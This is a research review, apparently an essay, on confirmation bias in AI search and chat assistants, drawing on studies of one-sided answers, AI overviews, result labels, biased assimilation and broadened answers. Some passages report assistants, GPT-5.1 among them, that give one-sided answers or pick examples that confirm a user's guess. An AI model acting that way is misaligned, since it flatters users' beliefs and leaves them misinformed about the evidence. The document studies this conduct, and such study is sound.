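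Gerritse, Hasibi and de Vries (2020) argued in *Bias in Conversational Search* that a user's profile can help correct bias as well as reinforce it, because a system with a record of someone's beliefs can identify which side they have not seen. They suggested a slider for choosing how varied the answers should be. They also proposed asking the same question with the user's profile, without it, and with an opposite one, a test that would suit today's assistants. If a coffee lover and a coffee hater get different accounts of the same heart studies, the difference comes from the profile.

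### How often answers give only one side

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited finished products, so its results reflect the combined effect of all these steps. It tested public AI search tools and deep-research tools, which search in several rounds and write long reports. The test used 168 slanted questions based on the debate website ProCon, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. GPT-5 then labelled each statement in the answers as for, against or neutral towards the question's slant. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against.

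That standard is easy to meet, since a single sentence about the other side is enough, but most answers failed it. The figures in the last column of the table are approximate because each is the average number of statements in an answer multiplied by the share that were relevant.

| System in August 2025 | One-sided answers | Relevant statements per answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 55% | 124 |
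| YouChat deep research | 63% | 24 |
| Perplexity deep research | 63% | 7 |
| GPT-5 web search | 70% | 14 |
| Gemini deep research | 80% | 3 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 95% | 5 |

The two worst results may reflect padding as much as slant, because an answer with only three to five relevant statements can easily miss one side. A shortage of relevant statements doesn't explain the results for GPT-5 deep research. Its reports averaged more than a hundred, and over half of the reports still left out one side entirely.

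The measure does not record which side was missing. An answer that only argued against the question's premise would also count as one-sided, although it would be the opposite of sycophantic. The evidence that answers followed the user is an example in which GPT-5 deep research received both wordings of the same debate and gave a one-sided answer to each. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Asking every question in both directions would show how often answers follow the user, and whether newer versions of these tools do better.

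### Chatbots compared with web search

A person who asks several neutral questions can still miss part of a subject if the assistant keeps making the same points. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how many different claims people would meet if they asked language models about a topic or read web pages on it. They put 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics to 27 models, split the answers into about 70 million claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They then calculated diversity from the share p of claims in each group:

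diversity = exp(−Σ p ln p)

If an assistant makes four points about coffee equally often, the diversity of its answers is 4. If one point makes up 70% of its claims and the others 10% each, the diversity falls to 2.6, because most users will hear the same point.

The most varied model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621 across the topics. The top Google results in January 2026, up to 40 pages for each topic, averaged 3,110, or 19% more. Wright and colleagues consider this a minimum, since they had too few pages to capture everything a search would turn up. Newer models were mostly more varied than older ones, which contradicts the fear that AI answers are steadily becoming more alike. Letting a model read search results raised its diversity by about 70% on average. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more and so repeat the same standard account. *On Epistemic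 Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) likewise found that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few familiar ones.

These figures describe what a whole population of users would see. A single user doesn't read 40 web pages or 200 answers, and someone who opens only the top result may learn less than someone who reads one AI answer. The figures also measure diversity rather than balance, so a model that listed a thousand different benefits of coffee and no risks would score very well.

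### Why good reasoning is not enough

An answer can mislead a careful reader even if every statement in it is true. Suppose the coffee drinker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that coffee is good for the heart. In this invented example, 70% of studies favour coffee if it is good for the heart, and 30% do if it is not. He asks for the benefits, and the assistant describes three real studies, all favourable.

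If he takes them for a random sample, each one multiplies the odds that coffee is good by 0.7 ÷ 0.3. Starting from even odds, he gets:

odds = (0.7 ÷ 0.3)³ = 12.7

He is now 93% sure. His arithmetic is correct, but he assumed that nobody had selected the evidence. The assistant was looking for favourable studies and would have found three whether or not coffee is bad for the heart, since some exist either way. The three studies are therefore not evidence for either case, and he should still be at 50%.

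A little suspicion would have made him less confident. If he had thought the studies were equally likely to be a random sample or a favourable selection, the chance of seeing three studies in coffee's favour would have been 0.67 if coffee is good and 0.51 if it is not. He would have ended up only 57% sure that coffee is good.

Batista and Griffiths analyse a subtler kind of assistant, which produces evidence as if the user's guess were true. A user who guesses that coffee is good would typically see seven favourable studies and three unfavourable ones, whether or not it is. If he treats them as a random sample, the odds that coffee is good come to (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, and he becomes 97% sure of his guess. This answer would pass the test in *DeepTRACE* because it includes both sides.

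Batista and Griffiths also prove that such an assistant does not change people's beliefs on average. If half of a group guesses that coffee is good and half that it is bad, each half becomes surer of its own guess and the group as a whole learns nothing. In their account, this can happen even when people have no preferred answer and read the evidence fairly.

### Rule discovery with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 participants with a version of Wason's number task. Everyone saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule, which in this version was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated their best guess and how sure they were. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1-Chat gave them another set of numbers that was supposed to fit the rule. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the numbers.

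| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| No instruction, but told to praise the participant | 11.8% | not reported |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

GPT-5.1, given no instruction about which examples to pick, had about the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. Participants grew slightly more confident, and hardly any found the rule. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might see 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. A random set such as 14, 6, 20 would have shown at once that the guess was too narrow.

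The gap between the default chatbot and random examples is large and well supported, but the smaller differences are less certain. The advantage of contradicting people's guesses over the default only just reached significance in a one-tailed test, and contradicting guesses did not reliably beat confirming them. One possible reason is that a contradiction can suggest another wrong rule. In the researchers' example, 2, 8, 14 rules out "up by two" but fits "equal steps". The change in confidence is also less certain because more people dropped out before the final confidence rating when the examples were random (16%) than when they fitted the guess (2%).

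The chatbot told to praise people did no worse than the default one, so flattery was apparently not the main problem. Removing compliments from an assistant would not fix its choice of examples. Batista and Griffiths do not know why GPT-5.1 chose the examples it did. It may have treated a request for help as a request for confirmation, or learned from human ratings to agree with users.

The task also favours this result because the real rule is broader than most people's first guess, and Klayman and Ha would expect confirming examples to mislead people in that case. Few people care about number rules, and Batista and Griffiths think the effect could be weaker or stronger for political beliefs, which are harder to shift but which a model may be more reluctant to challenge.

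## Which sources people open, and whether labels change it

Someone who suspects that an answer is one-sided can open the pages it cites and look for what the assistant left out, but few people do. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded a month of web browsing by 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI overview, people clicked on a source it cited on about 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with an overview, compared with 16% of pages without one. The study's figures for clicks on ordinary results match the 8% and 15% that Southern cites.

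The true figure may be a little higher than 1%, because Chapekis and colleagues counted clicks only on the first three sources in each overview. They also collected the overviews in April, by which time Google may have changed some of the links.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment to test whether overviews cause people to click less. Browsing records can't show this, because Google shows overviews more often for some searches than others. In the experiment, 1,065 American Chrome users installed an extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed every overview and moved the other results up. The table covers the searches for which Google produced an overview, about 42% of the total.

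| | Overview shown | Overview removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without any such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Clicks per search, overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |

An overview at the top of the page cut clicks almost in half. Overviews lower down made no difference, but Google chooses the position, so the searches may have differed too. PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%* takes its figure for the overall drop from a June revision of the paper, which originally reported 38%. People whose overviews were removed were just as satisfied with their searches, and over 95% of participants either noticed no change or weren't sure. Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to Google's AI Mode, where people clicked through to websites much less often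 than the group with ordinary results and overviews. That result is only suggestive because so many people dropped out of the AI Mode group.

There is much less evidence for chat assistants. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students used nine assistants and judged whether the answers were accurate. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, had the highest click rate on references, at about 12%. Students hovered over its references about 22% of the time, which showed them a preview. People probably click less in everyday use, when they haven't been asked to judge accuracy. Chat users in Sharma, Liao and Xiao's study also rarely opened references.

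### What is left of selective exposure

In the standard experiment on selective exposure, people have to choose an article to find out what it says. When an assistant summarises the articles, people learn something from all of them without choosing any, so the classic bias towards choosing articles they expect to agree with has less effect on what they learn.

The click rates can be used to estimate roughly how much less. Suppose that the links on a search page are evenly split between two sides and that people choose the congenial side 66% of the time. In 1,000 visits to search pages without an overview, they would open 150 results, 99 congenial and 51 uncongenial. With an overview, they would open 80 ordinary results and 10 cited sources, about 59 congenial and 31 uncongenial. The difference between congenial and uncongenial pages opened falls from 48 to about 28. This calculation leaves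 out the overview itself, which may be slanted.

The sources cited in an AI overview may be better than the ones people would have opened. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined 7,583 overviews and found that they typically cited eight sources. The five most common websites received 20% of these citations, compared with 47% of the links in the ordinary results on the same pages. The cited websites were also more credible on average. But readers who don't open the sources get this variety only if the summary reflects it.

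People who open a source may not be looking for agreement. If the coffee drinker reads that his habit could raise his blood pressure, he might open the source to find a flaw in it, but he might accept a reassuring sentence without checking. None of these click studies recorded whether a source matched the view of the person who opened it, so they don't show whether the two-to-one preference applies to citations.

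### Expertise, popularity and citations

People also judge a source by who wrote it and how popular it is. Schweiger and Cress (2019), in *How Confidence in Prior Attitudes, Social Tag Popularity, and Source Credibility*, tested whether such cues can outweigh a prior attitude. Their German participants listed arguments for and against antidepressants and psychotherapy. Most favoured psychotherapy, although research finds the two about equally effective against depression. Participants then looked for blog posts through a tag cloud, a set of clickable keywords with more popular ones in larger type. The researchers varied which treatment had the larger tags and whether a banner credited the collection to experienced professionals or first-semester students.

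Making antidepressant tags larger, to show greater popularity, raised the odds that people chose one by about 55%. Prior attitude made no clear difference to this choice. But tag size didn't affect how well people later thought the treatments worked.

Prior attitude mattered when people chose which posts to open, but only if they were unsure of their own arguments. For those people, each additional argument in favour of psychotherapy lowered the odds of opening a post about antidepressants by about 23%. The absence of this pattern among confident people fits Hart and colleagues' finding that confidence weakens the congeniality bias. Every post described a treatment as effective, so a bias towards yes answers would not explain the preference.

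The banner had no clear effect. Participants rated the students' credibility at 5.16 out of 7 and the professionals' at 4.87, a difference that could be due to chance. Schweiger and Cress suggest that the banners were too subtle. The researchers also tried to change people's confidence by having them recall times when they had felt sure or doubtful, but this failed too, so the study shows only a correlation between confidence and choice. Fewer than half of the 520 people who started the study were included in the analysis.

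In a chat answer, the citation is often the most visible sign of quality. *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025) tested whether citations help people trust an answer that contradicts their views. The researchers told GPT-4o to answer political questions as a Democrat, an independent or a Republican, with three citations or none. Then 66 Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative saw screenshots of the answers.

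Citations made no significant difference to trust, whether or not the answer agreed with the reader. Agreement did affect trust. On seven-point scales, people rated a chatbot that agreed with them 0.55 points higher for performance and 0.97 points higher for morality than one that challenged them. They trusted moderate answers about as much as agreeing ones. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of citations, and participants saw screenshots, so they couldn't open the links.

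*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports a live test with a commercial chatbot in which citations increased trust, even when the citations were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. They may have found bad links or checked because they already had doubts.

*Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (Łajewska, Balog and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar lack of attention to sources. The researchers wrote answers by hand, some with a missing or invalid source, and in 2023 asked online workers to judge them. These defects did not lower the workers' confidence in the answers. The workers were better at noticing when an answer covered only one side. People may find a slant harder to see when it matches their own, as the agreeing assistant's did in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues.

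### Warnings and hidden results

Most attempts to change which sources people open have been on ordinary search pages. In *This Item Might Reinforce Your Opinion* (2021), Rieger, Draws and colleagues covered some of the results that agreed with a person's view with a warning about confirmation bias, and people had to click a button to see them. People might have avoided these results because they took the warning seriously or because opening them took more effort. In a follow-up, *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics* (2024), Rieger, Draws and colleagues showed some people the warning without hiding the result.

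Participants in both experiments had a definite opinion on a question such as whether milk is healthy or whether students should wear uniforms. They saw 12 results in random order, six that agreed with their opinion (congenial) and six that disagreed. In the warning groups, four results carried warnings, either four congenial ones or four chosen at random. The table shows the share of clicks that went to congenial results.

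| Search page | First experiment (282 people) | Follow-up (307 people) |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 58% | 53% |
| Congenial results with a warning, hidden | 34% | 34% |
| Congenial results with a warning, visible | not tested | 41% |
| Random results with a warning, hidden | 55% | 56% |

In the follow-up, the warning alone lowered the share of clicks on results that agreed with the user's view by 12 percentage points, and hiding the results lowered it by another 7. Rieger and colleagues report a p-value of 0.004 for the full 19-point drop but none for the warning alone, so its effect is less certain than it looks. If the groups varied by similar amounts, the same test would give a 12-point drop a p-value of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. The warning probably helped, but another experiment would need to confirm it.

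Hiding results had a clearer effect, whichever results the researchers hid. Across all the groups with warnings, 24% of clicks went to the marked results when they were visible and 12% when they were hidden. Over half of the people with hidden results never revealed any. They may have heeded the warning, or just chosen something easier to open. Rieger and colleagues conclude that hiding results risks manipulating people, since a company could use it to steer them away from anything. They recommend using warnings without hiding the results.

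Neither version clearly affected how much people's attitudes changed. People who opened no results changed their attitudes by 1.01 points on a seven-point scale, about as much as those who opened some, who changed by 0.84 points. Part of this change may come from recruiting people with strong opinions, who tend to give milder answers when asked again. But the titles and excerpts may also have influenced people. If so, an AI overview could change people's minds even if they never open a source.

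A label can also state which side a result takes without warning against it. *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023) tested such labels, with and without explanations, on 203 people and found that they led people to click on more varied results. This is somewhat surprising, because labels also make it easier to pick out the agreeable results, as the titles do in the standard experiment. People may use the labels differently in their own searches at home.

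Search tips are meant to improve people's search habits. Bink and Elsweiler reported in 2024 that brief tips can improve how people behave on a results page. Tips could in principle keep working after they disappear from the page, which a warning on a particular result can't do.

### The order of the results

Whatever labels a page uses, the order of its results also influences which ones people open. In *Disentangling Web Search on Debated Topics*, Rieger, Kulane and colleagues (2024) asked 255 people to prepare for a mock debate on whether abortion should be legal or whether obesity is a disease. Each person saw ten results in one of three orders. One order alternated between the two sides. The other two each began with six results from one side, followed by two neutral results and two from the other side.

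| Order of results | Congenial results on the page | Clicks on congenial results |
|---|---|---|
| Six congenial results first | 60% | 72% |
| Alternating | 50% | 60% |
| Six uncongenial results first | 20% | 28% |

The order of the results had a larger effect than anything the researchers measured about the participants. But in all three groups, people clicked on results that agreed with their views more often than if they had chosen at random. When the page began with opposing results, people clicked further down, and some apparently skipped those results to reach the two at the bottom that agreed with them.

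People with strong attitudes made 66% of their clicks on results that supported their view, compared with 42% for people with weak attitudes. The share was also 66% for people who knew little about the topic, compared with 46% for those who knew a lot. The debate scenario may have lowered all of these figures, because people who expect a debate have a reason to read the opposing side. Rieger and colleagues describe the study as exploratory, so these differences need confirming.

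The order of the results did not clearly affect people's attitudes, and more than 60% of each group ended with exactly the attitude they started with. People were less likely to change their minds if a larger share of the results they clicked on agreed with their existing views. What they read may have caused this, or people who were unlikely to change their minds may have chosen more results that agreed with them.

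### Choosing outlets in advance

People can also choose their sources before they search. Google's Preferred Sources setting, introduced in 2025, lets them pick outlets to see more often among its top news stories. This could make search more one-sided if people pick outlets that share their views. In Robertson and colleagues' data, strong Republicans and strong Democrats differed more in their overall browsing than in the news Google showed them. If people choose the outlets they already visit, their search results should become more like the rest of their browsing.

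The effect could also be good. The coffee drinker might choose a medical journal over a website that sells coffee, and so see better evidence whether or not it agreed with him. Both outcomes are predictions, which researchers could test by comparing the outlets people choose with the setting on and off.

If an AI assistant used such a setting to decide which pages to retrieve, the setting would affect the answer even when the user never opened a link. One choice, perhaps made months earlier, could then influence every answer about the news. The user would have no list of results to remind them of the outlets they had left out.

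### Which remedies could work in a chat window

Researchers tested the warnings, labels and changes in result order on search pages. The table gives predictions of how each remedy would work in a chat window, based on what the remedy acts on.

| Remedy | What it acts on | Prediction for a chat window |
|---|---|---|
| Warning on congenial results | The choice of what to open | Little effect on links, since few people open them |
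| Hiding congenial results | The effort of opening them | Strong effect if it hides part of the answer, whatever that part says |
| Labels for each side | The choice between two visible sides | Could mark claims as well as links |
| Changing the order | Attention to what comes first | Could change the order of points in the answer |
| Search tips | The user's skill | Could improve questions and follow-ups |
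| Preferred outlets | Which pages the system favours | Could change the answer without any clicks |

Warnings lose more of their effect than other labels do when they move from a search page to a chat window. On a search page, people see a warning just before they choose what to read. In a chat, they have usually read a claim that fits their views before they see a warning attached to its source. The assistant could put the warning above the paragraph, but it would then be telling people not to trust text it had just written.

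A warning also has to go on the right content. Rieger and colleagues asked people for their opinions beforehand, but an assistant would usually have to infer them. The models that Jain and colleagues tested could infer some students' politics from their chats but not others', so an assistant would sometimes have to guess. A mistaken warning might do little harm if the text stays visible, but if the assistant hides the text, the user may never discover the mistake.

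Labels on claims avoid this problem because they don't depend on what the user believes. An answer about coffee could put the evidence of benefits and the evidence of harm under separate headings. But a coffee drinker could use the headings to skip the evidence of harm, much as people on the search page scrolled past results they disagreed with. An experiment on labelled answers would need to measure how long people spend on each part and what they remember from it, since clicks would show very little.

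Search tips depend least on page layout. Before answering, an assistant could suggest, as a simple form of coaching, that the user ask for the strongest evidence against coffee. The user would have to take the suggestion, but the opposing evidence would then appear in the answer, so he could read it without opening a source.

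## What people do with an answer that gives both sides

The coffee drinker may dismiss the evidence against coffee even if an assistant includes it in its answer. Psychologists have long worried about biased assimilation, in which people who read both sides accept the evidence they like and find fault with the rest. In the worst case, they end up more certain of their original view than if they had read nothing.

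### The death penalty experiment

Much of the worry goes back to Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford students and picked 48 with firm views, half in favour of the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two made-up studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. For each study, students first saw a card with the result, then a fuller account of the method with criticisms and replies. They rated how convincing the study was and how far their opinion had changed.

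*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) includes an exact replication of the experiment with 118 people online in 2014. Both experiments used scales from −8 to 8.

| Average rating | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
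| Reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 | +2.6 | −3.1 |

Both times, each camp found the congenial study more convincing and reported moving further towards its own side.

The students in 1979 rejected the unwelcome study only after reading about it in detail. When supporters of the death penalty had seen only a card saying that it does not deter murder, they reported becoming less favourable to it (−0.7). After they read the study's details and criticisms, they reported that the same study had made them more favourable (+0.7). The details may have helped them find objections. An AI answer is usually more like the card than the full account, so it might provoke less resistance, at least until the user asks what is wrong with the study. This is speculative, partly because the 2014 participants did not show the same initial shift towards unwelcome results.

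*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) used arguments from real interest groups, which the researchers expected to provoke stronger feelings. In two experiments, 126 and 136 students rated four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action. The researchers told them to set their feelings aside and said they would have to explain the controversy to other students. Participants still rated arguments for their own side as stronger, especially if they had strong views or knew a lot about politics. Health information literacy did not protect people in the heart disease experiment either.

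In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs and do more to refute them. *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026), a newer survey experiment with American adults, found that the more strongly people held a policy view as a matter of moral conviction, the more highly they rated scientific evidence that supported it. This suggests that people are also lenient toward evidence they like. An assistant that only encouraged people to be critical in general could leave that leniency uncorrected.

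The bias also appears on subjects that don't make people angry. In *A New Method for Re-Analyzing Evaluation Bias* (Jirschitzka, Kimmerle and Cress, 2016), visitors to a German website on digital teaching and a separate group of mostly students rated arguments about online courses and learning on mobile devices. People who favoured these methods found the arguments for them more persuasive, and the gap was larger for more extreme arguments. Ratings of the arguments against them showed no such consistent pattern.

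### Why a low rating can go with a changed mind

The death penalty experiment has two weaknesses. Every student read both studies, so there was no comparison group to show the effect of the evidence. Students also reported their own change of opinion, which they may have judged badly. Other researchers have repeated the experiment but measured attitudes before and after, and none found that attitudes became more extreme, according to the appendix by Guess and Coppock. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation in four studies, along with polarisation in the changes people reported.

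Taber and Lodge made the same criticism of self-reports. They measured attitudes with six questions before and after, and did find that some became more extreme, mainly among people with strong views and a lot of political knowledge. However, they too gave everyone arguments from both sides, so they had no comparison group.

Kuhn and Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) separates two changes that can both look like polarisation: someone with a moderate view becoming more extreme, and someone with no view forming a moderate one. Kuhn and Lao found that the first change happens after mixed evidence, but not often. The second is less worrying, since a person who had never thought about the death penalty is forming a first opinion.

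People can also rate a study as poor and still learn from it. Suppose two people read a study finding that coffee harms the heart. One was 90% sure that coffee is safe, and the other was 90% sure that it is harmful. Both think there is an even chance that the study is sound. Suppose also that a sound study reaches the right conclusion 90% of the time, and an unsound one half the time.

If coffee is safe, the chance of a study finding harm is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3. If coffee is harmful, the chance is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. For the person who thought coffee was safe, the probability becomes:

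P(safe) = (0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.79

The first reader goes from 90% to 79% sure that coffee is not harmful, and the second goes from 90% to 95% sure that it is. Both have moved towards the study's conclusion, but the first now thinks there is only a 26% chance that the study was sound, while the second puts the chance at 62%. They differ because a surprising result is a reason to suspect a mistake, and this result was more surprising to the first reader.

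The ratings in the death penalty experiment therefore do not prove that people refused to learn, or even that they reasoned badly. Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that people can even move further apart in their views after evaluating the same evidence without bias. But this does not show that real readers are unbiased. Kunda's caffeine experiments suggest that what people stood to lose affected how they judged the evidence.

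### Which way people move

Guess and Coppock ran three experiments in which they randomly assigned people to different evidence and looked for backlash, meaning that opinions moved away from what the evidence supports. The participant counts below include the corrections in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*.

- **Gun control.** In June 2016, shortly after the mass shooting in Orlando, 2,122 Americans saw a graph suggesting that strict gun laws go with either less gun violence or more, or saw no graph. Opinions hardly moved. The clearest effect was among supporters of stricter laws, who were 7 or 8 percentage points less likely to support them after seeing evidence against them.
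- **The minimum wage.** An online sample of 1,169 people watched two videos. Compared with people who saw one from each side, supporters of a higher minimum wage who saw two opposing videos wanted a wage $1.70 lower. Opponents who saw two favourable videos moved 0.8 points towards a raise on a seven-point scale.
- **The death penalty.** Another 686 people read two studies, in various combinations of favourable, unfavourable and inconclusive results. Going from two studies against deterrence to two in favour raised belief in deterrence by about one point out of seven, among supporters and opponents alike.

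Across all three experiments, 23 of the 24 estimated effects pointed in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant.

Support for the death penalty moved less than belief in deterrence did. The same change in evidence raised support by 0.68 points among people who already favoured the death penalty, but by only 0.23 among opponents. This makes sense if opponents think execution is wrong whether or not it deters murder. Someone can accept the facts in an answer without changing their position, so an experiment that measures only the position can miss what they learned.

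An average can hide a few people who move against the evidence, as Guess and Coppock acknowledge. If many did, opinions should be more spread out after people see the evidence. Opinions were more spread out in one of the four groups that saw a minimum-wage video from each side than in a group that watched neutral videos. The extra spread could mean that some people moved against the evidence, or only that some were persuaded more than others.

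Backlash does occur in some studies. Guess and Coppock cite work by Nyhan and colleagues in which correcting a false belief about vaccines made people who were already wary of vaccines less willing to get vaccinated, and a second study found the same. But when Wood and Porter tested corrections on 36 political issues, they found backlash on only one. When an assistant gives both sides, biased ratings are therefore likely to be common and backlash rare, though answers about vaccines deserve extra care.

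### Broader results and a broader chatbot

In the studies above, the researchers chose what evidence people saw. Leung and Urminsky tested what happens when people write their own queries and the search tool broadens the response without telling them.

In Study 8a, 333 people searched for the health effects of caffeine on a search engine the researchers had built. It showed them Google's results for their own term, for caffeine's benefits, for its risks, or for both. Afterwards, people who saw benefits viewed caffeine most favourably, followed by those who saw both. People who saw risks or the results for their own term viewed it least favourably. The results of ordinary caffeine searches apparently lean negative, which fits Leung and Urminsky's separate finding that Google's results for the most popular caffeine terms were more negative than those for a broad term.

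The other three experiments compared a response to the person's own query with a broader response. Higher averages mean a more positive view of caffeine, or of how thinking abilities change with age. The effect sizes in the last column are estimates from the published test statistics.

| Study | Topic and tool | People | Own query | Broadened | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8b | Age and thinking, search engine | 770 | 3.28 | 3.88 | 0.42 |
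| 9a | Caffeine, search engine | 193 | 4.22 | 4.72 | 0.31 |
| 9b | Age and thinking, chatbot | 793 | 3.40 | 3.98 | 0.39 |

In Study 9a, the list alternated between results for the person's own term and results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". An assistant could do the same by answering the question first and then widening the answer. The evidence for this mixed design is the weakest of the three (p = 0.036). The researchers also fell short of their preregistered sample size because of a fault in the link to Google.

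Study 9b is the closest to conversational search. Participants wrote a question about how age affects mental abilities, and a chatbot built on an unspecified version of ChatGPT answered it. Leung and Urminsky told the model to give one group the most relevant and accurate answer in bullet points, and the other a balanced view with pros and cons, several perspectives and additional details. Both kinds of answer were limited to about 250 words, so the broad answers did not have their effect because they were much longer.

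People rated the two chatbots about equally useful and relevant. The differences had p-values above 0.20. With almost 400 people in each group, this makes a loss of usefulness larger than about a quarter of a standard deviation unlikely. A smaller loss is possible, and it could matter to a company with millions of users. In a separate survey of 101 people, 84% said they would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button, but that is weak evidence that they would use one.

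In Study 9b, 56 participants (about 7%) said they had worded their question to confirm what they believed. The published averages with and without them imply that the broad answer made at least as much difference to them as to everyone else, although we might expect them to resist it. Leung and Urminsky did not make this comparison, and 56 people are too few to settle the matter.

### What the chatbot experiment leaves open

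Leung and Urminsky conclude that broader answers help people update their beliefs. Study 9b shows that the two answers led to different beliefs, but the researchers did not score accuracy, so it does not show which beliefs were closer to the truth. If most of the mental abilities people asked about do decline with age, a chatbot told to list pros and cons could have made its users too optimistic.

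A higher average also doesn't show that people with different views moved closer together. The average would rise by the same amount if everyone became half a point more positive, leaving optimists and pessimists as far apart as before. Better evidence on that question comes from Study 4, in which a broad search term modestly weakened the link between earlier and later beliefs.

The two sets of instructions differed in more than breadth. Only the narrow chatbot had to use bullet points, and only the broad one had to add details. A replication could keep the format the same and change only whether the answer includes the other side.

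Participants also gave their ratings straight after reading a single answer, so the experiment can't show whether the difference would last a week or whether people would remember both halves of the answer equally well. Earlier research gives some reason for doubt, since Hart and colleagues cite a small congeniality bias in memory.

The topics were also mild. Leung and Urminsky introduced the question about age by mentioning a debate over whether younger or older people make better leaders. They based the debate on criticism of President Biden's age but left out his name so that participants would not take partisan sides. They expect broader answers to have less effect on polarised topics, where people are more motivated to resist them.

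The nearest evidence on partisan topics comes from an experiment by Sharma, Liao and Xiao, in which a neutral GPT-4 assistant barely changed people's attitudes. However, its instructions didn't require it to include the other side in every answer, so participants could have received one-sided answers even though it drew on a balanced collection of documents. A proper test would use the two chatbots from Study 9b on the same partisan topic.

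### A balanced chatbot for people who believe conspiracy theories

In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who distrust the mainstream media would reject a chatbot that gives them mainstream news. Their chatbot, Infobot, offered eight headlines about climate change and summarised the ones people picked. Four presented mainstream views and four presented alternative ones, including two that described a secret plot. Infobot ran on Rasa, a tool for building scripted chatbots, and worked much like a menu. It did not write its own answers as ChatGPT does.

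The first study compared 84 Americans who strongly believed in conspiracy theories with 93 who did not. Everyone had to read at least four summaries. The believers trusted the chatbot more than the others did (5.48 out of 7 compared with 4.39), although the researchers had expected them to trust it less. They were also keener to use it again (5.86 compared with 4.05). The two groups chose similar mixtures of articles, with mainstream ones making up about 55% of the believers' choices and about 57% of the others'.

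That similarity is little evidence about selective exposure, because the two groups did not differ in how strongly they believed that humans cause global warming, so the mainstream articles were not clearly at odds with the views of the conspiracy believers. Dubey and colleagues ran a second study with 23 people who believed conspiracy theories specifically about climate change and 35 who did not. The believers again trusted the chatbot more, but a fault in the survey prevented the researchers from comparing what the two groups read.

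In the first study, believers spent less time than other participants on three of the four mainstream articles. On one of these, believers averaged 13 seconds and the other participants averaged 30. Believers may have been avoiding unwelcome information, but they also spent less time on one of the alternative articles. They were younger on average, so some of the difference could be due to faster reading.

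The high ratings may also partly reflect who was left in the sample. Dubey and colleagues recruited 311 people for the first study and excluded 134 for reading fewer than four articles or rushing. The reported age percentages are consistent with groups of about 180 believers and 131 others, which add up to the 311 recruited. If those group sizes are right, the study excluded more than half of the believers but under a third of the others. Believers who disliked the chatbot may have been among those who left early.

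Neither study measured whether anyone's beliefs about the climate changed. The results show that people will accept a chatbot that presents views they reject, at least when they are paid to use it once. The believers may have liked it because it treated their views as equal to mainstream science, which they felt the media did not do.

### False balance

*News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) reports Dubey's own warning that the same feature could legitimise misinformation by placing fringe views beside a scientific consensus. This is false balance, in which an answer gives two sides equal space although the evidence mostly supports one. A reader who sees four headlines on each side could reasonably conclude that climate scientists are evenly split.

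Equal space can also stop people from learning, even if they read without any bias. Take the earlier invented example, in which 70% of studies favour coffee if it is good for the heart and 30% do if it is not. Suppose there are ten studies, seven favourable and three unfavourable. One assistant describes three from each side, while another describes all ten. A reader who treats the studies as a random sample updates like this:

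odds after = odds before × (7 ÷ 3)^(favourable − unfavourable)

The table shows how sure two readers would be that coffee is good for the heart.

| | Doubter | Believer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| After three studies on each side | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| After all ten studies | 88% | 99% | 11 points |

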